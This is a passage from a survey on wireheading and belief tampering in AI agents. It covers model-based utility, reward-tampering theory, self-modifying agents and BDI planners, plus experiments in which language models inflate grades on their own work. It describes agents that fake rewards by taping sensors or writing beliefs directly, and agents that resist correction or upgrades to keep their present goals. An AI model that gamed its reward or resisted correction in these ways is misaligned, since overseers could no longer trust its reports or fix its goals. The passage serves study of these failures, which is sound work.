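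Some BDI agents have a goal test much like this one. If an agent's belief base only copies its latest percepts, testing its beliefs amounts to testing its observations. The door robot leaves the switch alone because its programmer gave it no plan for taping switches, not because of its goal test.

### Utility computed on a learned model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed to compute utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed. It then computes utility from the states of that model. In symbols,

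*u*(*h*) = Σ P(*z* | *h*, *q*) *u*_q(*h*, *z*)

Here *h* is the history of actions and observations, *q* is the model that best explains it, and *z* is one possible sequence of the model's hidden states. If the utility is 1 when the door is shut and 0 when it is open, *u*(*h*) is the probability that the door is shut, as with the averaged reward in the previous section.

The history includes actions, but the goal-seeking agent's utility function ignores them. Suppose a robot thinks a door is equally likely to be open or shut, and then tapes down the switch. If its model includes the tape's effect, the reading "pressed" is no evidence about the door, and Bayes' rule leaves the belief at 0.5. If the model omits the tape, two "pressed" readings raise the belief to 0.953, as with the sensor in the previous section.

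In the simpler of Hibbard's two examples, the environment contains a hidden variable *s*, which is either true or false. The environment sets *s* at random every fourth step and leaves it unchanged in between. At each step the agent guesses the next value of *s* and scores 1 if it is right. The agent normally observes *s*, but it can switch on a delusion box and choose its own observation instead.

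The agent first spends a training period only learning a model. If it switches the box on for a step or two and then off again, the observation usually returns to its old value. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so the learned model contains a variable distinct from the observation. The designer has defined utility in terms of "the environment variable that is observed", and the agent matches this description to *s* in its model.

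With the box off, the agent can be right on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it leaves the box on, it loses track of *s* and averages 0.5. The result would be different if the designer had scored the guess against the observation, since the agent could then set each observation to match its last guess:

| What the guess has to match | Average score with the box off | Average score with the box always on |
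|---|---|---|
| The next observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The variable *s* in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

The agent in the second row avoids the box only because it needs information. It has to see *s* once after each random change, so once it knows when the changes occur, it could leave the box on for the other three steps without losing anything. Hibbard notes the extreme case of an environment without randomness, where an agent with an accurate model doesn't need further observations and model-based utility no longer gives it a reason to keep them accurate. Such an agent would neither gain nor lose by using the box.

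Hibbard states that the paper argues from examples and doesn't prove that any broad class of agents will avoid deluding themselves. The method also needs some prior knowledge of the environment. A designer who writes "1 when John Smith is healthy" assumes that the agent's model will contain matches for both "John Smith" and "healthy". If nothing matches, the agent fails or has to keep learning.

The paper does prove in general that an agent won't rewrite its own utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain, discounts the future at a constant rate, and works in an environment that can't read or alter its program. The agent judges any rewrite by its current utility function, so it has no reason to adopt new goals just because they are easier. The proof doesn't guarantee that the agent's model is accurate.

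In his 2013 note, Hibbard accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one will have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair reply about models that are wrong everywhere, but a robot could have an excellent model of doors, corridors and carpets and a poor one of its own sensors. It would then do well at most tasks and still be vulnerable to wireheading.

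### Who writes the goal in the model's terms?

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the difference between the two kinds of agent into a pair of formulas. Let B(*s* | *a*) be the probability, in the agent's view, that action *a* leads to state *s*, and B(*r* | *s*) the probability of receiving reward *r* in that state:

- Reward-seeking agent: V(*a*) = Σ B(*s* | *a*) B(*r* | *s*) *r*
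- Utility agent: V(*a*) = Σ B(*s* | *a*) *u*(*s*)

The reward doesn't appear in the second formula, so the utility agent gains nothing by faking it. A chess-playing utility agent would try to reach a winning position, while a sufficiently capable reward-seeking one would make its sensors report a win. Everitt and Hutter compare the choice to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers a lifetime of pleasant delusions. Only the reward-seeking agent would enter the machine.

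But someone has to write *u*, and the agent evaluates it on its own internal description of the state. If that description is a pattern of numbers in a neural network, the designer may not know which patterns mean that the game is won. Everitt and Hutter therefore propose an agent that learns the utility function from rewards. For every state that an action could lead to, the agent predicts both the reward it will receive and the reward that the unknown true utility function would give. It may take the action only if the two predictions agree. Sabotaging a sensor guarantees a reward of 1 but not a good state, so the predictions differ and the action is forbidden.

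They prove that under this restriction the agent's choices depend only on states and on its current beliefs about the true utility function. The proof assumes that the two predictions agree whenever nobody has interfered with the reward. How to build an agent that reliably meets this assumption remained an open question.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, describe a general problem with learning goals from rewards. When we send an agent a reward because something in the world pleased us, it may conclude that we were pleased by sending the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that", because every reward it receives fits this hypothesis and the intended one equally well. An agent that accepts this hypothesis has a goal about the world, as Hibbard wanted, but only about its own reward channel, which is part of the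 world.

### Rewards computed from beliefs

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues looked for the exact assumptions under which Hibbard's idea works. They separate two kinds of tampering. An agent can tamper with its reward function, such as by rewriting its code, or with the function's input, so that a correct calculation runs on false information about the world. A driverless car tampers with the input if it exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. Formally, an agent tampers with the input if it changes the relation between the relevant facts and the observations beyond the range the designer intended. That range includes turning a camera but not taping a picture over the lens.

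They illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent should push diamonds into a goal area. The agent sees only four squares, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can also add fake diamonds to its own view. The agent gets the highest reward by filling all four squares with fakes and then facing the goal area.

The proposed remedy is to feed the reward function the agent's belief state instead of its observations. The agent has a model that forecasts its observations, and the belief state is the model's summary of what has happened so far. On the grid, the agent can clear the fakes from its view, and the real diamonds then reappear where it left them. The model therefore forecasts better if it keeps track of the real diamonds while the fakes cover them. A reward function that reads this part of the belief state is unlikely to count the fakes.

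This creates a new thing to tamper with, the predictive model itself. Suppose one model writes "90% sure of state 1, 10% sure of state 2" as (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement lists the states in the opposite order. The same reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways for an agent to plan when its model may change:

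- A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) takes into account that its later actions will follow from whatever model it has by then.
- A TI-ignoring agent plans as though its present model would choose all its later actions, even though this may turn out to be false.

They then ask whether influencing the model is an instrumental goal, meaning that the agent could influence it and would increase its reward by doing so. Both answers assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model is private, so the model and its belief states affect the world only through the agent's actions.

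Claim 8 is that a TI-considering agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. Claim 9 is that a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its future predictive models, provided the designer also builds it to assume that its later versions won't use their models as a source of information about the world. Claim 8 is limited to "may" because the argument uses causal diagrams, in which a missing path rules out an incentive but the presence of a path doesn't prove that there is one.

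Suppose an engineer wants to install better vision software in the door robot. A TI-considering robot might resist, because the new software could lead its later self to act on beliefs that its present reward function would score differently. It could have this reason to resist even if its present software mistakes open doors for shut ones. A TI-ignoring robot has no reason to resist the engineer, but it also has no reason to protect good software from an accident.

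Neither claim covers every way an agent can get a false reward. Everitt and colleagues say that belief-based rewards solve the input problem only if the reward function correctly determines from the belief state whether the task is complete. If it misclassifies some belief states, the agent may seek out those states without changing its predictive model. This is the same difficulty the designer has with neural networks. Claim 9 helps a little, because an agent that leaves its model alone keeps a stable relation between states and beliefs, which someone could in principle learn to interpret.

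The belief state must also include information about whether the goal has been reached. If no observation ever revealed whether a diamond was in the goal area, training a model to predict observations would not encourage it to track the diamond's presence there. The reward function can encourage the agent to check by giving reward only when it is clear that the goal has been reached.

### Better than a reading, worse than the door

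A goal defined on beliefs is safer than a goal defined on observations, but less safe than one defined on the state would be if a program could read the state directly. The difference shows when we give the robot an open door and a misleading switch:

| What decides success | The robot tapes the switch, and its model includes the effect of tape | The switch jams, and the robot's model has no jammed switches |
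|---|---|---|
| The latest reading | False success | False success |
| A belief computed from a model | No success | False success if the belief gets high enough |
| The actual state of the door | No success | No success |

Hibbard says that an agent would ideally compute its utility from the actual state of its environment, but that this is impossible. When writers on wireheading define utility on states, they usually mean states as the agent represents them, so the utility still depends on the agent's beliefs. In a simulation, however, a trainer can use the actual state. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes networks that learn to care for a recipient in a small artificial world. It scores them on the recipient's actual state because a network might falsify a report or hide an observation. Outside the simulation, such a network again has to infer the facts from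 its input.

The middle row also depends on how the agent forms its beliefs. Hibbard's remedy works because the model accounts for the agent's interference. A BDI agent adds a mental note such as `+shut` to its belief base without any model of what makes it true, so the note lacks this protection even though it is called a belief.

Planning over beliefs doesn't by itself prevent wireheading. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers an agent that plans optimally over its belief states and can permanently rewire its reward to the maximum. Under the paper's assumptions, rewiring yields more reward than any course of action without tampering. Even entirely accurate beliefs, including the belief that rewiring will increase its reward, don't prevent this, because the reward is still a signal that the agent can set.

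Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013), concluded that wireheading remained unsolved for rational self-improving agents above a certain level of ability, despite proposals for model-based goals. Wyeth and Hutter, in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), extend AIXI to a wide class of utility functions on histories of actions and observations, and prove that an optimal policy exists. They cite Hibbard's proposal as one of several forerunners. Their class also includes ordinary reward-seeking, so the proof doesn't establish whether an optimal policy would use a delusion box.

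### Experiments with trained agents

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a simple version of the case against observation-based rewards. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, honest work yields an average reward of at most *c*, with *c* below 1, and every state offers an action that sets the observed reward to 1. Taking that action is then better than honest work by at least 1 − *c*. The result is easy to prove because the assumptions imply that tampering always succeeds and has no later penalty.

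They tested it on two fairly small language models that graded their own answers. When the grade was the reward, Llama-3.1-8B learned to give its one-sentence summaries nearly full marks, but their measured quality stayed at about 0.05. When the model was trained on measured quality instead, that quality reached about 0.20. Some of the inflation had another cause, since models also overrated their summaries when the grades did not affect the reward. Mistral-7B inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got three quarters of the answers right, so tampering did not always replace the task.

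*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a defence based on the idea that an agent should judge changes to itself by its present goals. When the agent has a surprising experience, it trains one copy of itself with that experience and another without it. It predicts how each copy would behave and scores the behaviour with its current estimates of reward and value. It learns from the experience only if doing so doesn't lower the score. The method needs some early training data free of tampering.

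An agent with this defence performed about as well as one trained on the true reward in all seven test tasks. In one task, the agent waters tomatoes, and stepping onto a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The defence worked there only when the researchers supplied a model that tracked the real state of the tomatoes. With a model that predicted what the agent would see, stepping onto the bucket counted as success. This is close to a direct test of Hibbard's requirement, but the experiment did not show how an agent could learn a model of the real state by itself.

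All these arguments concern what a good planner would prefer. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) found an agent that wireheaded even though this was a poor choice by its own reward. The agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It was also rewarded for relieving three simulated needs, and it had a button that reset those needs directly. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the button tampers with the reward function's input. Pressing it could earn at most 0.75 per attempt, and in every layout Metoyer checked, some way of solving the task earned more.

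A standard learning algorithm solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the button, but in only 2 with it. The best policy would have pressed the button once or twice and then gone to the goal, but the trained agents behaved almost at random. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar drop, from 20 successful runs in 20 to 4, with a reward that an automated search had designed. By the end, those agents pressed the button less often than a random agent would.

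So the button seems to have interfered with the agents by disrupting their learning, and they had not settled into pressing it repeatedly. A proof that an optimal agent has no reason to tamper would not have prevented this. In Metoyer's door task, a penalty of 0.1 per press was enough to restore success in every run.

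## When an agent would change its belief instead of the world

An agent tampers with its belief if it acts to change the belief it uses to test for success without achieving the goal, for example by taping down a switch. A belief test alone gives neither a BDI agent nor a belief-space planner a reason to do this, and several other conditions must also hold before either would choose to.

### Five premises

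An agent will tamper with its belief if all of these hold:

- Belief test: the agent's later belief decides whether it has succeeded.
- Shortcut: some action would raise that belief without achieving the goal.
- Foresight: the agent's model predicts the rise.
- Ranking: the agent ranks plans by the belief it predicts it will have, not by its present estimate of whether the goal will be true.
- Price: the shortcut is cheaper or surer than any plan that achieves the goal, by enough to put it at the top of the ranking.

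An agent that carries out its top-ranked plan will then take the shortcut. This argument is an inference from the work on belief tests and wireheading, and none of the works discussed so far states it in this form. The premises are sufficient for tampering, but not all of them are necessary, since an agent can also tamper by accident or out of habit.

Removing any premise blocks the argument, but some are hard to remove in practice. A trainer can remove the belief test in a simulator. Outside the simulator, the robot still needs its own rule for when to stop, and a caretaker who relies on the same switch as the robot can make the same mistake.

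A designer could remove the shortcut by putting the switch in a steel housing and stopping plans from writing to the belief base. But in their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to hold indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way round most defences.

Without foresight, a robot has no reason to pick up the tape. But if it learns by trial and error, it might tape the switch once for some other reason, finish early, and become more likely to do it again.

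One deterrent to tampering is the loss of information, because an agent that blinds its sensor may need that sensor later. Everitt and colleagues point out that this deterrent disappears when the agent and its reward function use different observations. For example, a robot that steers by camera and uses the switch only to tell when it has finished loses little by taping the switch.

The ranking premise takes longer to assess, because for many agents the two ways of ranking give the same result.

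### Taping the switch

Suppose again that the robot thinks the door is equally likely to be open or shut, and that its sensor reads "shut" for 90% of shut doors and 20% of open ones. A push shuts an open door 80% of the time and leaves a shut door shut. The robot also has tape, which would make the sensor read "shut" every time.

The program's planner predicts the results of each action, and its estimator turns readings into beliefs. The two may have different information about tape.

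If both model the tape correctly, taping the switch is not a shortcut, because the readings leave the robot's belief at 0.5.

If neither models it, the planner predicts the same readings with or without tape. It predicts an average later belief of 0.5 and a 42.5% chance of two "shut" readings either way, so it has no reason to use the tape. If the robot taped the switch, perhaps to secure a loose cable, and then wrongly stopped, that would be false success by error, because it did not tape the switch to change its belief.

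The robot has a reason to tamper if its planner models the tape but its estimator doesn't, because the planner then predicts a belief of 0.953 after two readings, whatever the state of the door. This mismatch could arise if an engineer wrote the estimator without accounting for tape, and the planner later learned from experience which actions lead to a high belief. Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez remark that the "environment" of an action-choosing program includes its estimator, so a planner that learned to predict that environment would learn the estimator's mistakes too. The planner in Donley and Moore's aircraft already has information that the estimator lacks, but it uses that information to allow for the estimator's errors.

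Forgetting can have the same effect. Knowing about tape protects the robot's later belief only while the estimator has a record that the robot used tape, and a belief base that holds only current percepts has no such record.

The robot might instead write to the belief directly, by setting the stored probability of "shut" to 1. A mental note in a BDI program is a simple version of this. An accurate model of the write doesn't keep the later belief accurate, because the write replaces the estimator's result.

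| Plan | Average later belief that the planner predicts | Planner's present estimate that the door will be shut |
|---|---|---|
| Push the door | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tape the switch and read it twice; the estimator allows for tape | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Tape the switch and read it twice; the estimator doesn't allow for tape | 0.953 | 0.50 |
| Write "shut" into the belief state | 1 | 0.50 |

A robot that ranks plans by the middle column prefers the write, then the tape that its estimator can't allow for, and only then the push. A robot that ranks by the last column pushes the door. The difference between the columns for an action *a* is:

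Σ Pr(*h* | *a*) × [*b*ₕ(*G*) − Pr(*G* | *h*, *a*)]

Here *h* is a possible sequence of later readings, *b*ₕ(*G*) is the agent's belief in the goal after those readings, and Pr(*G* | *h*, *a*) is the probability that its present model assigns to the goal given the same readings. The sum is the amount by which the agent expects to become overconfident. By the expected-belief result, it is zero for an agent that keeps a single model, remembers what it has done and updates by Bayes' rule. So an agent that ranks plans by average later belief can gain from tampering only if it predicts that it will be overconfident. This too is an inference from the definitions.

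Everitt and Hutter use a similar equality as a safeguard for agents that learn what to value. They require that an action not change the agent's expected belief about the true utility function, although the evidence it then receives may change its belief. In their comparison, deciding to look for milk in the fridge shouldn't change your belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Someone who decided to look while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes would break the rule.

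A version for the door would permit an action only if the two columns of the table agree. It would allow the push, forbid the write, and forbid the tape when the estimator can't account for it. It can't block tampering that the planner doesn't foresee, but the robot wouldn't choose such an action to change its belief.

### Ranking by present or by later standards

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study the same choice of standard for agents that can rewrite their own goals. At each step, their agents may replace their utility function or their policy, the rule by which they choose actions. The paper compares three ways of valuing the future:

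- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that point.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts its later actions from the policy it will have by then.

In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it reset its own utility function. A hedonistic agent resets the function to give 1 in every situation. If it discounts each further step by a factor γ, this is worth 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible value. An ignorant agent is indifferent to such changes, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent leaves the function alone because it predicts that it would win fewer games if every move scored 1.

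Everitt, Filan and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal under the original utility function. Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy avoids modifying itself. The new theorem covers every optimal policy, even when the agent breaks ties at random.

Consider the plan "write `shut`, then push" for the door robot. A hedonistic robot gives it a value of 1. An ignorant robot gives it 0.90, the same as a plain push, because it assumes it will still push after writing. A realistic robot gives it 0.50 because it predicts that writing `shut` will end its goal, so it will never push. A robot that judges by the right standard can therefore still write `shut` by accident if it doesn't predict how its belief test will affect its later behaviour.

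This is an analogy, because the theorem assumes that changes to the agent don't affect its beliefs about the world. The theorem doesn't cover the tape either. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note in a footnote that their chess agent might still alter the chessboard program so that it reports high rewards. Similarly, if a realistic robot's utility function depended on the switch's reading, the robot would have a reason to tape the switch, because its present function gives the highest score to a future in which the switch reads "shut". To avoid tampering, the robot has to predict the state of the door itself with its present model and judge that state by its present standard.

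Abram Demski gives an example of this in *Stable Pointers to Value II*. An agent that assesses plans with its present utility function avoids what Demski calls the "easy problem of wireheading", the incentive to hack its source of reward. But if that function is a classifier trained on camera images of bridge-building, the agent can satisfy it by playing a video of bridge-building to its camera. Trainers could label such tricks as failures, but they can't think of every trick in advance.

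Demski next considers a classifier that takes the state of the agent's world model as its input. The agent might then reject a new trick for the right reason, namely that the plan doesn't build a bridge. If the agent later revised its model of physics, it could relearn the classifier from the original examples.

However, people had to label those examples. "Building a bridge" could mean "a situation that people labelled as bridge-building for this system", which fits the labels at least as well as the intended meaning. More examples can't rule this out, because people would have to label those too. Demski suggests asking people to judge imaginary cases in worlds where nobody is labelling anything, but the system would then have to explain its model in terms they understand.

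A commenter on the post asks whether this is just overfitting, as when a system that learned to play the piano in a green room treats the room as part of the task. The problems differ in that a trainer can change the room's colour but can't remove the act of labelling from labelled examples.

The objection applies to learned goals. A designer who writes *shut* into a hand-built door model needs no labelled examples, but must know which variable in the model stands for the door.

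Ranking by present standards has its own drawbacks, which Everitt, Filan and colleagues acknowledge. A realistic agent resists correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. If its utility function changes as it learns what people value, it has a reason to make itself stop learning. It may also stop exploring, since exploration usually lowers expected utility in the short run. Their theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification will do. If the robot's present model wrongly implied that taping the switch pulls the door shut, ranking by present estimate would favour the tape.

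Knowledge goals need a different score because they are about a later belief. If the robot has to find out whether a door is blue, it could rank plans by how likely it now thinks its later answer is to be correct. Writing "blue" into its memory would then score only 0.5 if it thought both answers equally likely. Painting the door would still score 1 unless the question referred to the original colour.

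### Which designs would take the shortcut?

In plain AgentSpeak, the interpreter chooses a plan by its trigger and context. Meneguzzi and Luck (2009) note in *Leveraging New Plans in AgentSpeak(PL)* that plans in such architectures usually carry no further information about their consequences. The interpreter therefore doesn't predict whether a plan will raise a belief, or rank plans by that prediction. When the door robot wrongly believes it has succeeded, the cause is an error or a plan that somebody wrote, such as one with an unchecked mental note.

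Meneguzzi and Luck add a planner to this language. A programmer gives the agent a list of beliefs that should all hold at once, and the planner looks for a sequence of existing plans that produces them. It first turns each plan into an operator, which describes when an action is possible and what it changes. The plan's context becomes the precondition, and the belief additions and deletions in its body become the effects. In their worked example, the plan for moving an object from A to B has only two steps, which delete the belief that the object is at A and add the belief that it is at B.

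Suppose that the door robot has these two plans:

```
+!close_door : at_door <- push; +shut.
+!log_shut   : true    <- +shut.
```

The programmer meant `log_shut` for when a caretaker phones to say that the door is shut. In plain AgentSpeak, it runs only if something calls it. After the translation, both plans are operators that add `shut`, and `push` has disappeared because it neither adds nor deletes a belief. A robot in the corridor would have to drive to the door before using `close_door`, but `log_shut` needs no preparation, so a planner that prefers short plans will pick `log_shut`.

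The robot may then repeat the mistake without planning again. The interpreter stores each new plan ahead of the plan that calls the planner, so it tries stored plans first when the same goal comes up.

Meneguzzi and Luck write that the generated plans "ensure that a certain world-state is true", but the translation guarantees only the listed beliefs, and only if nothing interferes. Since the planner has no separate variable for the door, it can't predict that the door will stay open. Its choice fits the definition of belief tampering, although it doesn't predict that a belief will be false.

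A K-fluent planner, whose goal is K*shut*, can fail in the same way. The basic translation by Palacios and Geffner is sound, so it wouldn't produce an operator that adds K*shut* while leaving the door open. But if someone adds a `tape` operator by hand with the effect K*shut*, the planner will use it whenever doing so gives the shortest plan. The translated problem has no separate fact *shut* to check the operator against.

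A Bayesian planner with a correct model gains nothing from a reading it knows to be worthless, but it may gain from a worse sensor if it ranks plans by their chance of reaching a belief threshold. In the earlier example, a robot that started with a belief of 0.9 and needed 0.95 could declare success more often with a sensor that missed nearly half of the open doors than with a perfect one. If the robot can make its good sensor that bad by loosening the switch, and the penalty for pushing the door is high enough, it has a reason to loosen the switch, even though its later beliefs will be perfectly calibrated. Loosening the switch gains it nothing if it instead ranks plans by its present estimate of the probability that the door will be shut.

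| Design | How it chooses | Would it choose to change its belief instead of the door? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AgentSpeak | By trigger and context | No; it does so only where a programmer wrote such a plan |
| GOAL in its 2002 form | By the programmer's rules | No; it does so only where a rule calls for it |
| AgentSpeak(PL) | By searching over belief additions | Yes, if a plan that only adds the belief gives a shorter route |
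| K-fluent planner | By searching for a plan that reaches K*shut* | Yes, if it has an operator that adds K*shut* alone |
| Bayesian planner that ranks by present estimate | By the chance that the door will be shut | No, if its model is correct |
| Bayesian planner that ranks by later belief | By average belief or by the chance of reaching a threshold | Not by a reading it knows to be worthless; yes by a direct write, and with a threshold it may spoil a sensor |

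These verdicts are inferences from how each design works. Nobody has reported an experiment in which these designs had a roll of tape.

### Did BDI and planning research anticipate wireheading?

The BDI and planning literature describes much of the structure an agent would need to tamper with its own beliefs. GOAL is a clear example, since its agents could end any goal by inserting the goal's formula into their belief base. But de Boer and colleagues present insertion as an ordinary belief update, and its formal resemblance to tampering doesn't show that they saw a danger in it.

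Better evidence would be a passage in which an agent prefers to change its belief because that is easier than doing the task. Two earlier works come close. The designers of UWL, who introduced `find-out` in 1992, saw that an agent with the goal of knowing a door's colour could paint the door, which meets the letter of the goal in an unwanted way, but the agent's resulting belief is true. The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* warns of agents that delude themselves, but only in its advice on measuring performance, and doesn't apply the warning to the rule for when a BDI agent drops a goal.

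BDI researchers did discuss false beliefs, but as errors. One likely reason is that their agents followed plans that programmers had written. Another may be the assumption that the environment is fully observable, which the survey *Planning in BDI Agents* attributes to virtually all interpreters of BDI languages. If an agent can observe everything relevant, its beliefs should match the facts, and the only way to make it believe that a door is shut is to shut the door.

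Adding a planner removed the first of these protections. Meneguzzi and Luck warn that new plans may interact badly with existing ones and that a large plan library may slow the agent's responses. Neither warning covers a plan that makes the agent believe it has reached its goal when it has not.

Later work on wireheading took one tool from planning research, the belief state. Everitt and colleagues build their belief-based rewards on belief states, citing a 1998 paper by Kaelbling and colleagues on partially observable environments. But they suggest that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the tampering problem itself, while designing the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved the change beneficial. Their account of related work mentions no BDI language. Everitt, Filan and colleagues also start outside BDI research, from Stephen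 Omohundro's 2008 argument that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals. Some BDI author may have seen the problem independently, but nothing in these papers indicates that BDI research led to the theory of wireheading.

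## Agents whose beliefs come from vision and language models

Many recent robots form beliefs by giving a photograph to a learned model and asking, for example, whether a door is shut. With a door switch, an engineer who knows that the switch can jam can add that possibility to the robot's model, so that the robot stays unsure when it should. But nobody can list all the ways in which a learned model goes wrong, and a second photograph from the same angle may lead to the same error. A language model can also infer what follows from the agent's beliefs, or track the state of the world in the text it generates, with no separate belief base.

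### A vision-language model as the sensor

The robot system of Zhao and colleagues uses the same stopping rule as earlier belief-space planners but gets its beliefs from a vision-language model. The model uses the robot's pictures to label each predicate, such as "the drawer is empty", as known true, known false or unknown. A planner then builds a plan using K-fluents and optimistic assumptions about what the robot will see. The robot acts, takes new pictures, updates the labels and plans again if something unexpected turns up. The system reports success when the goal holds in the belief, and failure when the planner finds no plan.

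For some predicates, the prompt asks separately whether the fact is known to be true and whether it is known to be false, and tells the model to say no if it can't tell. Two noes amount to "unknown", an answer the model never gives directly. This default is sensible because the robot keeps working when a fact is unknown. But the wording of the prompt also affects what counts as knowing. The prompt gives "you see only a single color inside" as an example of grounds for believing that a container is empty. A cup full of black coffee could pass that test. The sample answers in another prompt say that an apple is inside a bowl and that the same bowl is known to be empty.

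Besides assuming correct observations when planning, Zhao and colleagues assume that neither time nor the robot's actions destroy information. An unknown fact can become known when the robot updates its beliefs, but a known fact never becomes unknown. A new observation can still change a fact from "true" to "false". They rely on replanning to deal with wrong observations.

That remedy does not address false beliefs, because the planner can schedule an information-gathering action only for a fact that is still unknown. If the model labels a half-open door as shut, the planner has no action for checking it again. The robot will correct the mistake only if a later picture happens to show the door, and if the shut door was the whole goal, the loop has already ended.

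Zhao and colleagues tested the system in a simulated environment built from real photographs, with 10 random seeds per task. In one task, the robot moved cups that were in plain view. In another, it had to empty a drawer without knowing what was inside. In the hardest, it had to find sealed boxes, weigh them and throw away the empty ones, which took at least 14 steps. All the methods in the table used GPT-4o for vision and language.

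| Method | Moving cups | Emptying a drawer | Weighing boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-space planner with labels from the vision-language model | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| The vision-language model labels predicates; a language model plans | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| The vision-language model writes captions; a language model plans | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| The vision-language model plans end to end | 30% | 0% | 0% |

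The second row is the most informative comparison because that method also used labels from the vision-language model but had no explicit way to handle uncertainty. It never completed either task with hidden contents. The belief-space system's advantage therefore probably came from representing what it didn't know and planning to find out, though the two methods also used different planners.

The results don't show how often the robot stopped too early. A run failed if the robot used up its steps, got stuck or did something illegal, such as picking up a full cup. Zhao and colleagues don't separate false success from other failures, although they could have, since the environment held the true state. They also ran the system on a real Spot robot, which looked into three cups and removed the empty ones, but they present this as a demonstration and give no success rate.

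### A trained policy with no stored belief

Running a planner and a belief estimator on a robot takes a lot of engineering. In *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents*, Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues (2026) use them only during training. They want robots to follow rules about what they know as well as what they do. In their example, a household robot must make sure its user doesn't leave home without what they need for the day. A robot trained only on rewards might learn to predict from other clues when an umbrella is needed, and never ask.

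Christoffersen and colleagues use a planner in a simulator, where it tracks a set of possible states and produces example runs. A neural network then learns to imitate these runs from raw images. The right action is usually to continue the current task, so a network trained in the ordinary way tends to miss the moments when it should switch. To correct this, the researchers add the average error at those moments to the average error over the whole run. They also let the network learn from its own successful runs if they take at most 10% longer than the planner's solution.

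In the Scavenger test, an agent searches three to six rooms for a hint that identifies one of three floor markers, then goes to that marker and makes a guess. It fails if it hits a wall, picks the wrong marker or guesses before it has the information. Without that last condition, an agent could ignore the hint and still pick the right marker a third of the time.

The trained network succeeded in more than 90% of runs, whether the hint was a picture or a sentence. Agents trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in at most 5%. One kind found the hint nearly every time but never learned to use it. Each method had only one training run. When there were more rooms than in training, the network's success rate fell to 80% for eight rooms, 50% for twelve and 36% for eighteen, with 50 runs at each size.

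The planner's model allows the optimistic assumption that the robot will find the hint at the next location, but it requires a separate checking step to confirm this before the robot can guess. Christoffersen and colleagues leave that step out of the network's training because it involves no movement. The network learns the order of events from the examples and has no explicit belief that an engineer could inspect. The published success rates do not show how many failures were early guesses and how many were collisions.

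### Language models inside BDI programs

Some BDI programs also use language models. The survey *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes ChatBDI, which combines language models with an architecture based on Jason, and NatBDI, whose beliefs and plans are written in ordinary language. NatBDI chooses plans with an inference model, which classifies whether one piece of text follows from another. A plan is usable if the model classifies the plan's context as following from the agent's beliefs.

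In Jason, the door robot's first plan ends the goal at once if `shut` is in the belief base. A NatBDI version would instead use an inference model to check whether "the door is shut" follows from the robot's beliefs. The robot might hold the true belief "I pushed the door firmly", and the model might wrongly infer from it that the door is shut. The robot would then falsely conclude that it had succeeded, even though every sentence in its belief base was true.

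Agiollo and Omicini also cite work in which language models generate plans for abstract BDI goals. BDI agents have mostly avoided belief tampering because people wrote their plans. A language model asked for a plan to achieve `shut` could return one whose only step is the mental note `+shut`. A programmer would need to check for such plans before the agent ran them.

### Beliefs in the model's own text

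Many agents built on language models have no belief base. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) still describes such an agent as having a belief state, which is its subjective understanding of an environment it can't observe directly. In practice, this understanding may exist only in the text the model has read and written so far.

Some designs give that text more structure. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), an agent that predicts events stores a probability and a summary of its evidence, and a language model rewrites both at each step. The process resembles Bayesian updating, but the model applies no explicit likelihoods, so the guarantee for threshold goals doesn't apply. If such an agent stopped when its probability reached 0.95, only measuring its accuracy would show whether it was right 95% of the time.

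An experiment with a simulated household robot shows that accurate sensing isn't enough for an agent to judge correctly whether it has reached its goal. Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, gave language models tools for looking around, moving, grabbing and placing objects. Information about the objects came directly from the simulator, so there were no camera errors. The robot had to put three objects on a shelf and then, in a second task, swap two of them. At the end of each task, the model recorded whether it had succeeded, and the researchers compared this record with the simulator's state.

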